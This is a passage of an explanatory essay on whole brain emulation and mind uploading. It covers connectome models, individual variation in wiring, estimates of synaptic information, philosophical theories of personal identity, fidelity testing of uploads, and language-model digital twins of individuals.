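Even the right wiring and the right task did not fully determine how each cell type behaved. One cell type prefers upward motion in real flies. Some of the 50 versions got this right, but in others the cell preferred downward motion or had no preference, and those versions detected motion almost as well. A single measurement from a live fly would have ruled out the wrong versions and settled how two other cell types behave. Lappalainen and colleagues found in a separate simulation that knowing synaptic strengths also helps. In artificial networks whose neurons made 80 per cent of their possible connections, a model given only which neurons were connected predicted activity poorly, with a median correlation of 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9.

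Neither fly model tests whether the copied details are specific to one animal. Shiu and colleagues took their wiring from one fly and tested their predictions on others. Lappalainen and colleagues assembled their wiring from partial maps and repeated the same local pattern across the whole eye. The models' success suggests that flies share the relevant wiring, as one would expect for feeding and vision. Neither model reproduces differences in what individual flies had learned.

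More recent work has the same limit. Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) used a reconstruction of an adult fly's brain to study how a fly grooms the part of its head that was touched, which is again something normal flies do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations combining a worm's nervous system, body and surroundings now reproduce basic behaviours.

Extending the training method to a person would be difficult. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that early models based on connectomes show some promise, but that the challenge is to do the same for a whole brain when nobody knows what most of its circuits do. Memory makes this harder still. Engineers can train a model to detect motion because they know the right answers, but to give one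 a person's memories, they would already need to know what that person remembers.

### How much wiring differs between individuals

If every fly had the same wiring, the library could include it. To test this, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared both sides of one fly's brain with a map of about half of another's, counting all the synapses from one cell type to another as a single connection. They found that 53 per cent of the second fly's connections also appeared in the first.

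The two sides of the first fly's brain didn't match much better. About 60 per cent of the connections on one side also appeared on the other. The two sides have the same genes and life history, so most of their differences probably come from chance during development or from errors in the map. The chance differences still have to be copied from the scan, because no one could predict them from a library.

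Strong connections were far more consistent. A connection with more than ten synapses appeared in the other hemispheres over 90 per cent of the time. Such connections were 16 per cent of the total but contained about 79 per cent of the synapses. A single-synapse connection in the second fly had a 42 per cent chance of appearing on a given side of the first fly's brain. Some strong connections still varied. One neuron received 34 synapses from a particular cell type on the right side of the first fly's brain, and none on the left or in the other fly.

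So a library could supply much of a fly's strong wiring, but not its weak connections. Anatomy alone can't show how much the weak ones matter. They might be harmless noise or include part of what a fly has learned. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, an earlier version of the same study, gives some reason for caution. The most common cell type in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other, so an average of the two would not describe either fly accurately.

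These are only two flies, and nobody has two complete human connectomes to compare. People learn far more than flies do, so wiring probably differs more between two people than between two flies.

### What the wiring leaves out

A perfect map of someone's neural connections might not be enough to emulate their brain. In the McGovern Institute collection, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, draws this lesson from the failure to emulate the worm. He proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings from the whole animal as it behaves. His colleague Jeffrey Brown says researchers have not agreed on what would be good enough. Some think recordings of activity would suffice, while others insist on biophysical accuracy.

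Deng is right that wiring alone has failed, but that doesn't show where the missing information must come from. If the chemistry is the same in every worm, researchers could measure it in a few and put it in the library. If it depends on what each worm has experienced, they would have to measure it in every worm they copied. Recording and mapping the same animals, then comparing the results across animals, could help tell these possibilities apart.

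The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a connectome leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can change how whole circuits behave. In the worm, they act on every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can make a person calm or excited, probably without changing any connections. A copy of an energetic person's wiring might therefore be sluggish, and if it had no desires, it might do nothing.

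Mandelbaum sees two possible responses. One is to accept that consciousness depends on biology itself. The other, which he calls subneural functionalism, holds that the properties that make up a mind lie below the level of neurons, perhaps as far down as individual molecules. Either would remove much of the appeal of emulation, which was supposed to work without recording everything in the brain.

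This is a good objection to copying only the connectome. It is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose level 5 includes chemical modulation and whose level 6 includes transmitter concentrations. It also doesn't show that all this chemistry must be copied from the individual. An antidepressant can change a woman's mood without erasing her childhood memories. If serotonin has similar effects in most brains, the library could describe those effects, and the scan would need to supply only her usual serotonin levels and the density of her receptors. These could matter a great deal to her temperament, but recording them would take far less data than recording every molecule.

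Mandelbaum's argument concerns consciousness, mood and motivation, and does not claim that memories are stored at a level smaller than the synapse. Other researchers take that possibility seriously. The proposed storage sites include chemical changes to proteins and DNA inside neurons, and the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite an experiment in which dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on neurons where most excitatory synapses form, disappeared when brain tissue was chilled. They say the spines came back in the same places when the tissue warmed up, so something other than the spines may record where they belong. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, concluded that most studies support a role for synapses in storing memory but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

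### What neuroscientists believe about memory

Poo and colleagues (2016), in *What is memory?*, claimed that there was a clear consensus that memories are stored in specific assemblies of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 to find out whether this consensus existed. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory or closely related topics, and the other 279 came from the abstract lists of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

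Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular details. But a majority thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. These answers are compatible if the molecules matter because they reveal how strong a synapse is. Only 45.6 per cent agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the brain, molecules included, and 32.1 per cent disagreed.

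Two survey questions came close to testing the idea of a library. The first asked respondents to imagine a detailed structural map of one animal's brain, together with recordings of every type of brain cell from other members of its species. The median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that an emulation built from these could, in theory, reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour. With recordings from the animal's own brain cells, the estimate rose to 62 per cent. Respondents therefore thought that a library might be enough, but that individual recordings would help considerably. How much of the increase came from those recordings is uncertain, because the second question also told respondents to assume that the map had all the detail that memory requires.

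The medians also don't show how sharply the respondents disagreed. When the team asked how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would still contain at least some readable memories, the median answer was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. The median was 30 per cent among the memory specialists and 50 per cent in the conference group, a difference that could be due to chance.

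Only 12.1 per cent of the specialists and 7.3 per cent of the conference group responded. The invitation mentioned memory but not emulation, which should have limited the bias towards enthusiasts. The team has its own interest in the subject, since one author works at the European Biostasis Foundation and another has written a book arguing that we should abolish death. Some respondents described their own answers as wild speculation, and a survey of what some neuroscientists expect can't show where memories are.

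### How much information do the synapses hold?

A rough calculation shows why a library could not supply all the synaptic strengths. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely the brain sets these strengths. They looked in rat hippocampus for pairs of synapses that one neuron makes on the same branch of another. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so they should be equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

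The paired synapses were nearly the same size, with a typical variation of about 8 per cent. Across all the synapses measured, the largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. About 26 sizes fit in that range if each is roughly 17 per cent larger than the last, and an ideal observer could tell adjacent sizes apart 69 per cent of the time. Since 2 to the power of 4.7 is about 26, each synapse could store about 4.7 bits. A stricter standard gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

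A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. At 4.7 bits each, their strengths could hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each stores 2 bits because it can take one of four forms, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The synapses could hold nearly 80,000 times as much information as the genome.

The genome therefore can't list each person's synaptic strengths. It could still contain compact rules that generate many of them, just as a short computer program can draw a complicated picture, but a library could include the same rules. The library could not include the strengths that depend on chance and on a person's experiences, which probably store memories such as that of his wedding.

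The calculation leaves out the wiring. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* (2014) treats a synapse's location as a separate store of information. A location can store at most log₂(N) bits, where N is the number of places the synapse could have formed. If the synapse could have connected to any of 1,000 nearby neurons, the limit is about 10 bits, more than twice the estimate for synaptic strength. Any molecular information that doesn't affect a synapse's size would add to this total.

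The total may also greatly overstate what an upload needs, because it measures storage capacity rather than the amount of information stored. It applies an estimate from at most 20 pairs of synapses in one region of the rat brain to the entire human brain, and it uses size as a stand-in for strength. If size does indicate strength, engineers could estimate strengths from an ordinary electron microscope scan.

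The brain does not keep all its synapses. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) notes that small spines can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years. Some theorists therefore think that memories are spread across large populations of synapses and do not depend on any single one. If they are right, an upload could have many synapses slightly wrong and still keep the person's memories.

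## Does survival as an upload depend on how closely it matches the original?

If memories can survive small errors in the synapses, an imperfect upload might still remember the dying man's wedding. But would the one remembering it be him? The case for fitting an upload to one person rests on three premises:

1. A person survives only as someone who is psychologically continuous with them, which means that overlapping chains of memory, intention and character link the two.
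2. This continuity depends on the person's particular memories and traits.
3. Individual features of the person's brain hold those memories and traits.

If all three are true, the dying man can survive as an upload only if it is an individual emulation. This is only a minimum requirement, and even a perfect copy might not be him. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, and on some views that reject it, how closely the upload matches him makes no difference. All of this assumes the upload is conscious.

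### What has to carry over

The third premise has the most evidence behind it. Most of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 agreed that connections and synaptic strengths are the main store of long-term memory. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) put nearly the same statement to people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later, and 17 of 21 agreed. Their agreement adds little evidence, because much of their field depends on the statement being true.

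However, engineers might not have to read every memory from the brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a superintelligent AI reconstructing a person from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's testimony. The result would still have to match that person, so the upload would need the same data, but some of it could come from outside the brain.

The second premise does not specify how much of a person has to carry over. The philosopher John Locke held that people are responsible only for what they remember doing. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that this can't be right as an account of survival, because people forget things all the time. For example, he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. His improved version starts from direct connections, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the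 act that carries it out, or between earlier and later stages of a lasting belief or desire.

Parfit calls having such connections psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees. Connectedness is strong if at least half as many connections hold from one day to the next as in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The chains are necessary because a man of sixty may have few direct connections to himself at twenty but is still the same person.

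Parfit adds that the continuity must have the right kind of cause, and he distinguishes three versions of this condition. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause at all.

Suppose a stroke has destroyed the dying man's memory of his wedding, and the engineers rebuild it from a video and the guests' recollections. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a climber is knocked unconscious and later learns from a companion what he heard just before he fell. Years later the climber seems to remember hearing it. What he seems to remember is accurate, but it isn't a real memory, because it came from the companion's report. On the narrow version, the rebuilt memory of the wedding doesn't count either, because it came from the video and the guests. But no other memory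 in a scan-and-copy upload counts, however accurate, because the brain that held it no longer exists. On the widest version, even the rebuilt memory could count.

### The two-copies objection

Suppose a scanner could copy Dave's brain without harming it. Chalmers calls the man who walks away from the scanner BioDave and the upload DigiDave. We would naturally say that BioDave is Dave, with a claim to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. Destructive scanning would have produced exactly the same upload, so if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain would make DigiDave Dave.

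Making the upload more accurate wouldn't resolve this objection, because DigiDave may already match Dave perfectly. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have the same kind of mind, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would not survive through the twin.

Defenders of uploading have several replies:

- **The closest continuer.** Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. That is BioDave if he exists, and DigiDave otherwise. Critics find it strange that DigiDave's identity should depend on what happens to somebody else.
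- **Both are Dave.** This implies that BioDave and DigiDave are one person, even though they may soon be in different places thinking different things.
- **Fission.** Dave is identical to neither but survives as both, much as a person might if surgeons put each half of their brain into a new body. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply, though it leaves two people with a claim to one house.
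- **Two people all along.** The philosopher David Lewis, as Parfit reports, proposed that a case of division involves two people who shared a single early stage. Applied to uploading, there were already two Daves before the scan.
- **Types and tokens.** A novel survives the loss of one printed copy. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, accepts that uploading loses the particular individual, or token, but argues that it saves the type, and that this may be worth the cost.

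The objection shows that identity requires more than psychological continuity, since two people can be continuous with the same original. Parfit's criterion therefore adds that continuity must not branch. But he doesn't think branching is anything like death. In his version, a machine on Earth scans him and builds a replica on Mars, but damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live. The replica promises to care for his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit argues that this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica is somebody else. Anyone who cares about being the person who wakes up on Mars will find that hard to accept.

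### Would it help to go slowly?

Chalmers also argues for the optimists' side. He imagines surgeons replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work exactly the same way. After 100 months, none of the original brain remains. Dave is surely still Dave after one month. If he is the same person each month as he was the month before, he is still Dave at the end.

One could deny this by saying that one of the replacements killed Dave, but the surgeons could have worked neuron by neuron, and it is hard to believe that losing one neuron could be fatal. One could instead say that he died gradually, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be killing all of us. The same surgery could take hours, minutes or seconds. If the speed never matters, Dave should also survive when the surgeons replace his whole brain at once.

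Chalmers's two arguments have opposite conclusions, so at least one must fail. He leans towards optimism and would be happy to upload gradually, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading.

Wiley and Koene argue that a person would survive either both methods or neither, because the methods differ only in how fast the parts change and how far away the new brain is, and neither difference could plausibly decide whether somebody lives or dies. Weber, replying in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, thinks it makes sense to treat the two methods differently.

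Weber's answer relies on immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later states. In transeunt causation, by contrast, one object acts on another. A tree that replaces its cells gradually remains the same tree because mostly old parts produce each new stage. If every cell were replaced at once, only new parts would produce the next stage, and the result would be a new tree. Scan-and-copy uploading is like the sudden replacement because a new machine produces the upload's first thoughts.

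He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. After ten units, the object has 97 old parts to cause its next state if one part is replaced per unit, 85 if five are replaced, and 70 if ten are replaced. So the speed of replacement can matter.

However, the result depends heavily on the three units. If an artificial neuron becomes part of the brain after firing a few times, replacing a brain over an afternoon might be no worse than doing it over ten years. Weber gives no way to measure how long this takes. He also accepts that his view requires either a sharp cut-off or some cases where survival is indeterminate, and he doesn't claim to have proved that people would survive gradual replacement.

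*Whole Brain Emulation: Invasive vs. Non-Invasive Methods* (2014) uses the same distinction to reject every method that reconstructs a brain from a scan. Its neo-Lockean account of the self bases identity on psychological continuity, but requires the self to sustain that continuity mainly through immanent causation. Reconstruction involves too much transeunt causation, whether or not the scan destroys the brain. The chapter recommends replacing the brain in steps, with parts too small to have any psychologically relevant structure. On this view, being scanned at all should worry the dying man more than the quality of the scan.

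### Views on which no copy is enough

Biological theories reject the first premise. They hold that people are organisms, so a person survives only as long as the organism does. Parfit's physical criterion instead requires enough of the brain to continue as the brain of a living person. On either view, a person does not survive as an upload made from a scan, however closely it matches the original.

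Not all of these views rule out gradual replacement. Weber points out that if a person is an organism and the brain is not essential to it, the person could survive with an artificial brain in a living body.

If survival depends on keeping the same brain, an upload may not need to match the original closely. According to Parfit, the philosopher Bernard Williams concluded that a person would survive as long as their brain remained the brain of a living person, even if surgeons removed every psychological connection. If he is right, and Weber is right that a gradually replaced brain is still the same brain, surgeons could replace a dying man's neurons with average parts from a library and he would survive, but with nobody's memories, an outcome few people would pay for.

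Philosophers are divided on these theories. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent favoured a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a copy from new matter, but none about uploading. Thirty-eight per cent thought the person would survive and 31 per cent that they would die. In a later survey cited by McKenzie and colleagues, 35 per cent chose survival and 40 per cent chose death.

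Parfit thinks this disagreement matters much less than it seems. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he imagines that he is partly paralysed and surgeons can graft his head onto the healthy body of his identical twin, whose brain has died. On a view that ties identity to the whole body, the man who wakes up would be the twin. Parfit would have the operation anyway, because whether that man counts as him depends only on whose heart and lungs keep the brain alive, and nobody thinks that this matters in itself.

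Parfit's general argument is that identity consists in other facts, such as which cells and memories continue, and that only those facts can matter. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that those facts may matter because they make up identity. He adds that if only the lowest-level facts mattered, and everything consisted of particles, nothing would matter at all. Parfit replies that someone who knew every fact about a person's particles would still have a lot to learn about the person, whereas someone who knew all the facts about bodily and psychological continuity would only have to decide how to use words.

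This is a good reply to the point about particles, but it is less persuasive to somebody who cares about identity for its own sake, as most people who want to be uploaded may. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that the usual reasons for wanting to become posthuman make sense only if identity is more than physical and psychological patterns, while the usual reasons for thinking people can become posthuman assume that identity is only those patterns.

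### From an exact match to a stranger with his name

Parfit holds that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, whatever the cause. On this view, an upload's closeness to the original is important, but survival need not be all-or-nothing. Parfit (1973) wrote that identity is "only in its logic 'all-or-nothing'; in its nature it has degrees."

Suppose engineers scan and destroy the dying man's brain, then build seven emulations from it, using less of his data each time and filling the gaps with averages from other people. Suppose also that 10,000 direct connections normally hold from one day to the next. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the theories imply.

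| Emulation | What it keeps of him | Direct connections | At least half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything | 10,000 | Yes |
| B | Everything except his last month | 9,500 | Yes |
| C | His character, skills and adult memories | 7,000 | Yes |
| D | His character and skills, and a few memories | 5,000 | Yes |
| E | The same as D, with one connection missing | 4,999 | No |
| F | His temper, his sense of humour and a few scenes | 800 | No |
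| G | His name | 0 | No |

To avoid the two-copies objection, suppose they switch on only one of the seven. If any reliable cause is enough, the man survives as D but not as E. It is hard to believe that one connection could decide whether he lives or dies. Parfit didn't mean half to be a precise boundary, and said that nobody could plausibly define exactly how much is enough.

F is a problem for the original argument. It resembles him more than it resembles anyone else, so it is an individual emulation, yet the match falls far short of half. An upload could therefore be tailored to him and still not preserve enough of him.

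The half rule also allows a great deal of change if it happens in stages. Suppose the engineers start with A and revise it on five successive nights, each time keeping a random 60 per cent of its connections to the previous day's version. Every version is strongly connected to the one before, so the chain never breaks. But the last version keeps only about 8 per cent of A's direct connections to him (0.6⁵), the same as F, yet the rule counts only the last version as him. Someone who cares mainly about connectedness, which Parfit considers more important than continuity, would have little reason to prefer one to the other.

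Parfit's best-known argument about cut-offs uses a similar series, the Combined Spectrum. He imagines surgeons replacing more and more of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's, until the person who wakes up is a replica of Garbo with no connection to him. Parfit is obviously still there at the start and gone by the end. If there must always be an answer to whether he survives, then at some point replacing a few more cells kills him, and no experiment could find that point. Asking the patient wouldn't help, because people can be wrong about who they are. Emulations A to D would all say that they were the dying man, and G might too if the engineers told it that it was.

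Parfit concludes that the question "Will it be me?" is empty in the middle of such a series. Anyone who knew which connections held would know everything about what would happen, just as someone who has replaced half the parts of a stereo doesn't need to discover whether it is still the same stereo. On this view, F would preserve a little of what the man has reason to care about, and G would preserve none of it.

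Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) sets out an objection to the view that survival can be indeterminate. If it is indeterminate whether I will be the person who wakes up in a white room, it must also be indeterminate whether I will see the room, and that seems impossible. Parfit can reply that somebody will definitely see the room, and that only whether to call that person me is indeterminate. He admits that this is very hard to believe when the person will be in agony.

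The theories therefore put the cut-off in different places.

| View | Does a closer match help him survive a scan? | Where is the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and bodily views | No | Before A, so all seven fail |
| Psychological continuity with its normal cause | No | Before A |
| Psychological continuity with any reliable cause | Yes, up to a point | Between D and E, if half is the right threshold |
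| Closest continuer | Yes, if the link is close enough | It also depends on whether there is a better candidate |
| Parfit's view of what matters | Yes, all the way from G to A | There isn't one |
| An indivisible soul | Only if the soul goes with the copy | Sharp, wherever the soul is lost |

### What amnesia suggests

People with amnesia seem to show that a person can lose a great deal and survive. Parfit notes that most of them forget their past experiences and many facts about their own lives, but still know other facts and remember how to speak or swim. He suggests that continuity of intentions, character and other features could be enough to preserve identity even in complete amnesia. If so, an upload that had forgotten every event in the original person's life could still be that person.

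But the comparison is only partly fair. A patient with amnesia has the same brain and body as before, so biological theories also imply that she has survived. An upload has only its psychological connections to the original. Our confidence that the patient has survived may come mostly from seeing her still there in the hospital bed, and that would be no evidence either way about emulation D.

Some abilities that remain shouldn't count in the upload's favour either. Emulation G might speak English and know how to swim, but it would have learned both from the library, whereas D's English would come from the original person's.

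### What biostasis practitioners expect

Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people who work in biostasis to complete a questionnaire, and 22 replied. The questionnaire included a question about what they thought of whole brain emulation as a way of reviving them.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect revival with continuity of experience | 13 |
| Lean towards it | 3 |
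| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean against it | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be revival | 4 |

73 per cent at least leaned towards calling it revival, and 23 per cent leaned the other way. The sample was tiny, drawn from the researchers' own contacts and the speakers at a biostasis conference. McKenzie and colleagues expect people in the field to be more optimistic about it than other scientists are. They also cite a survey of cryonicists, people who favour preservation by freezing, in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

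The wording makes the result harder to interpret. "Mostly or fully" groups people who are certain with people who have doubts, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. The answers also combine revival with continuity of experience, which someone who agreed with Parfit might want to separate. Respondents who weren't interested in biostasis for themselves had to guess what somebody else would say. Most importantly, everyone had to imagine an emulation "done optimally" (emulation A), so the answers can't show how much these people thought they could lose and still survive.

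Building an emulation and asking it would not settle the matter either. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would wake up enthusiastic, while that of someone with philosophical doubts might be horrified to learn what it was.

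## How would fidelity be tested, and should an upload's faults be repaired?

An upload's own opinion can't establish that it is the dying man, but engineers could still measure how closely it resembles him. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) define fidelity as the degree of correspondence between the real person and the emulation, and propose measuring it with a battery (a large set of different tests). Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit devoted to whole brain emulation, and they assume that emulation will work.

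### Scoring an upload by its match

Some tests compare network activity. Engineers would check how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, how strongly their firing is correlated and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. They would need many such measures because there is no simple way to compare two systems with so many parts.

These tests are hard to apply to a person. Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, so engineers would have to compare the upload with a partial recording or with activity typical of human brains. A match with typical activity would show only that they had built a good generic emulation. A model can also match one person's activity without capturing its causes. According to *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026), current whole-brain models can reproduce individual patterns of activity,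 but most can't predict the effects of intervening in the brain.

Psychologists already have many other tests, which measure cognition and behaviour. In the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one shown, say, two places earlier. In the Stroop test, the person sees the word "red" printed in green and names the colour of the ink. Linssen and Koene also suggest mazes, planning puzzles, retelling a story and playing a musical instrument.

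Finally, in personal tests, the upload would have to recall particular events from the original's life and show the original's expertise.

Linssen and Koene would score all of these by how well the upload matches the original rather than how well it performs. If the original was dyslexic, the upload should be too. Suppose the dying man has dyslexia and reads aloud at 90 words a minute. An upload that reads at 200 words a minute would be a less faithful copy, even though it reads better.

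People also vary from day to day. If the man reads at 85 words a minute on Monday and 95 on Tuesday, an upload that reads at 93 is within his normal range. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that over long periods an upload should match the whole range of things the person might have done, and how likely each was. He calls this climate fidelity, because a good climate model gets the usual weather right without predicting the weather on a given day. This standard suits brains, since their activity may be too chaotic for any model to track. But it requires much more testing before the scan, because one session can't show how much a person varies.

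### False synchrony and missing memories

Linssen and Koene give two examples of faults that a test battery should catch. The first arises because a computer can't follow a neuron's voltage continuously and instead calculates it at fixed time steps. Suppose the step is 1 millisecond and two neurons should fire 0.3 milliseconds apart. If both reach their thresholds within the same step, a simple simulator will treat them as firing together. Across a whole network, this can make neurons fire in unison when the real ones would not.

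This false synchrony fades as the time step gets shorter, but halving the step roughly doubles the computation. Engineers could look for the fault without the original brain by rerunning the emulation with a shorter step. If the activity changes, the step in the first run was too long.

The second fault comes from the scan. People who checked a reconstruction of a fly larva's brain found signs that it left out some synapses. The same error in a human scan could erase or distort an upload's memories, and the upload would seem to have retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. How much it lost would depend on where the errors fell and how robustly the brain stores information. Engineers could use more computing time to improve the reconstruction, but each increase would help less than the one before.

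Most memory tests would not detect the loss of personal memories. An upload of a 74-year-old man could do as well as he did on the N-back task, which tests only what someone can hold in mind for a few seconds, and remember nothing of his wedding. Asking about the wedding would reveal the gap, but no set of questions could cover everything the man remembered.

### Why passing every test would not be enough

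Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for assessing fidelity. Researchers don't know which tests are essential, which ones measure the same thing or how close a score has to be. They also generally can't tell what a pattern of spikes means, so they may not know whether a difference between two patterns matters. The choice of tests also depends on social norms and on which sources of information people trust, and these will change.

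"Necessary" is right only for fidelity, since the surgeon might survive as an upload that failed the test of her expertise.

Uploading could also change people even if the process made no errors. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body could alter someone's personality, desires and goals. A cautious man might become reckless once he had a backup. If a personality test then gave a different result, engineers couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake or he had reacted normally to his new situation. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest giving the first set of tests straight after the upload, before the person has much time to change.

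Some faults take time to appear. If the engineers got the rules for strengthening synapses slightly wrong, the upload might behave normally on its first day and learn badly for months afterwards. Later tests could catch this, but by then the upload would also have changed for ordinary reasons.

Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by first testing their methods on a synthetic brain. Carboncopies (2025) describes a planned competition, the Brain Emulation Challenge, in which the organisers generate such a brain and give researchers the kind of data a scan might provide. Because the organisers know how the synthetic brain works, they can tell researchers where a reconstruction went wrong. Success would show that a method can recover a brain from such data, if real brains resemble the synthetic ones in the ways that matter.

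### Fidelity at a price

Greater fidelity takes more computation or memory. A detailed model of one neuron may divide it into thousands of compartments. Simpler versions use fewer, but their errors grow gradually as the number falls, so there is no obvious point at which to stop simplifying. Storing each number more precisely also takes more memory. Storing one 64-bit number for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take 800 terabytes for those numbers alone, compared with 100 terabytes for 8-bit numbers. If Bartol and colleagues are right that a synapse's size encodes fewer than five bits, 8 bits might be enough to store its strength, though rounding could still erase the small changes that occur during learning.

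Linssen and Koene expect competing operators to sell emulations in tiers, as internet companies sell different speeds. A cheap tier might use simpler neurons and longer time steps, while an expensive one might run faster than a biological brain and be backed up more often. People who could not afford a high tier might have to live with mental impairments, and those who could would have an advantage in business. Competition might also bring prices down for everyone.

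One proposal is for the law to set a minimum level of fidelity, but such a law would be difficult to write while nobody agrees on the tests. A minimum based on performance would also conflict with the proposal's rule of scoring each upload against the original person. A faithful upload of a man with dementia could fail it, and an upload of a brilliant man could pass after losing half his abilities. The law would instead have to require a minimum match with each person's own results, so everyone would need to take the tests before being scanned.

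### Could his wife tell the difference?

A simpler test would be to ask the people who knew him. In an ordinary Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a personalised Turing test, the judge knows the original person and tries to tell him from the upload. This is the limiting case of Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion 6a.

Brunet offers a way to score it. If a is the proportion of trials in which the judge answers correctly, then:

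indiscernibility = 1 − |2a − 1|

A wife who can only guess is right half the time, so the upload scores 1. If she is right in 75 per cent of trials, it scores 0.5. If she is wrong every time, it scores 0, because she can evidently tell the two apart and has only mixed up their names. The score also depends on who is judging and for how long. An upload might fool a stranger but not the man's wife. Ten conversations over six months might also reveal things that ten thousand messages in a week would not.

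If scanning destroys the brain, the original person can't answer questions during the test. He would have to record his answers before the scan, which makes the test less thorough because his wife could not ask him anything new.

The greater weakness is that the test measures only outward behavior. A company could use his letters, recordings and social media posts to build something that talked like him, without scanning his brain. Researchers have tried building copies of individuals from records, but as far as the published evidence goes, nobody has done this well enough to fool a spouse for months.

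### Copies built from records

These copies, often called digital twins, use large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Researchers give the model information about a person and tell it to answer as that person would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their life stories to their views of society. The participants also completed surveys and played games for real money. In the latest version of the study, the team gave this information to Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, and had it predict each participant's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The team withheld the participant's answers to the questions the model had to predict.

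| Method | Answers correctly predicted |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the group's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Language model with age, sex and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with the interview and the surveys | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic copies and the participants' own consistency, which is a lot for a few hours of self-description. But the extra information did not help in the economic games, where people decide how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. The fuller copies' choices differed from the participants' by an average of 0.29 on the study's scale, compared with 0.27 for copies built only from demographic facts.

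*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported worse results. The team made a copy of each person by giving a language model, mostly GPT-4.1, all the answers that person had already given to more than 500 questions. The same people were then invited to join 19 new, preregistered studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and misinformation. The team compared the responses of the 1,784 who took part with their copies' responses on 164 measures.

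They scored accuracy by distance, so a copy that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 got 0.833. The copies averaged 0.748. This sounds good until one learns that random answers scored 0.629 and copies with only demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference from the full copies that could easily be due to chance. (These scores give credit for near misses, so they are not comparable with Park's percentages.)

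With the full record, the copies' answers did rank people more accurately. Across participants, the correlation between a person's response and their copy's averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for copies given only demographic facts. Even so, the copies' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The copies also differed from one another less than the people did on 154 of the 164 measures, and newer models did not solve the problem.

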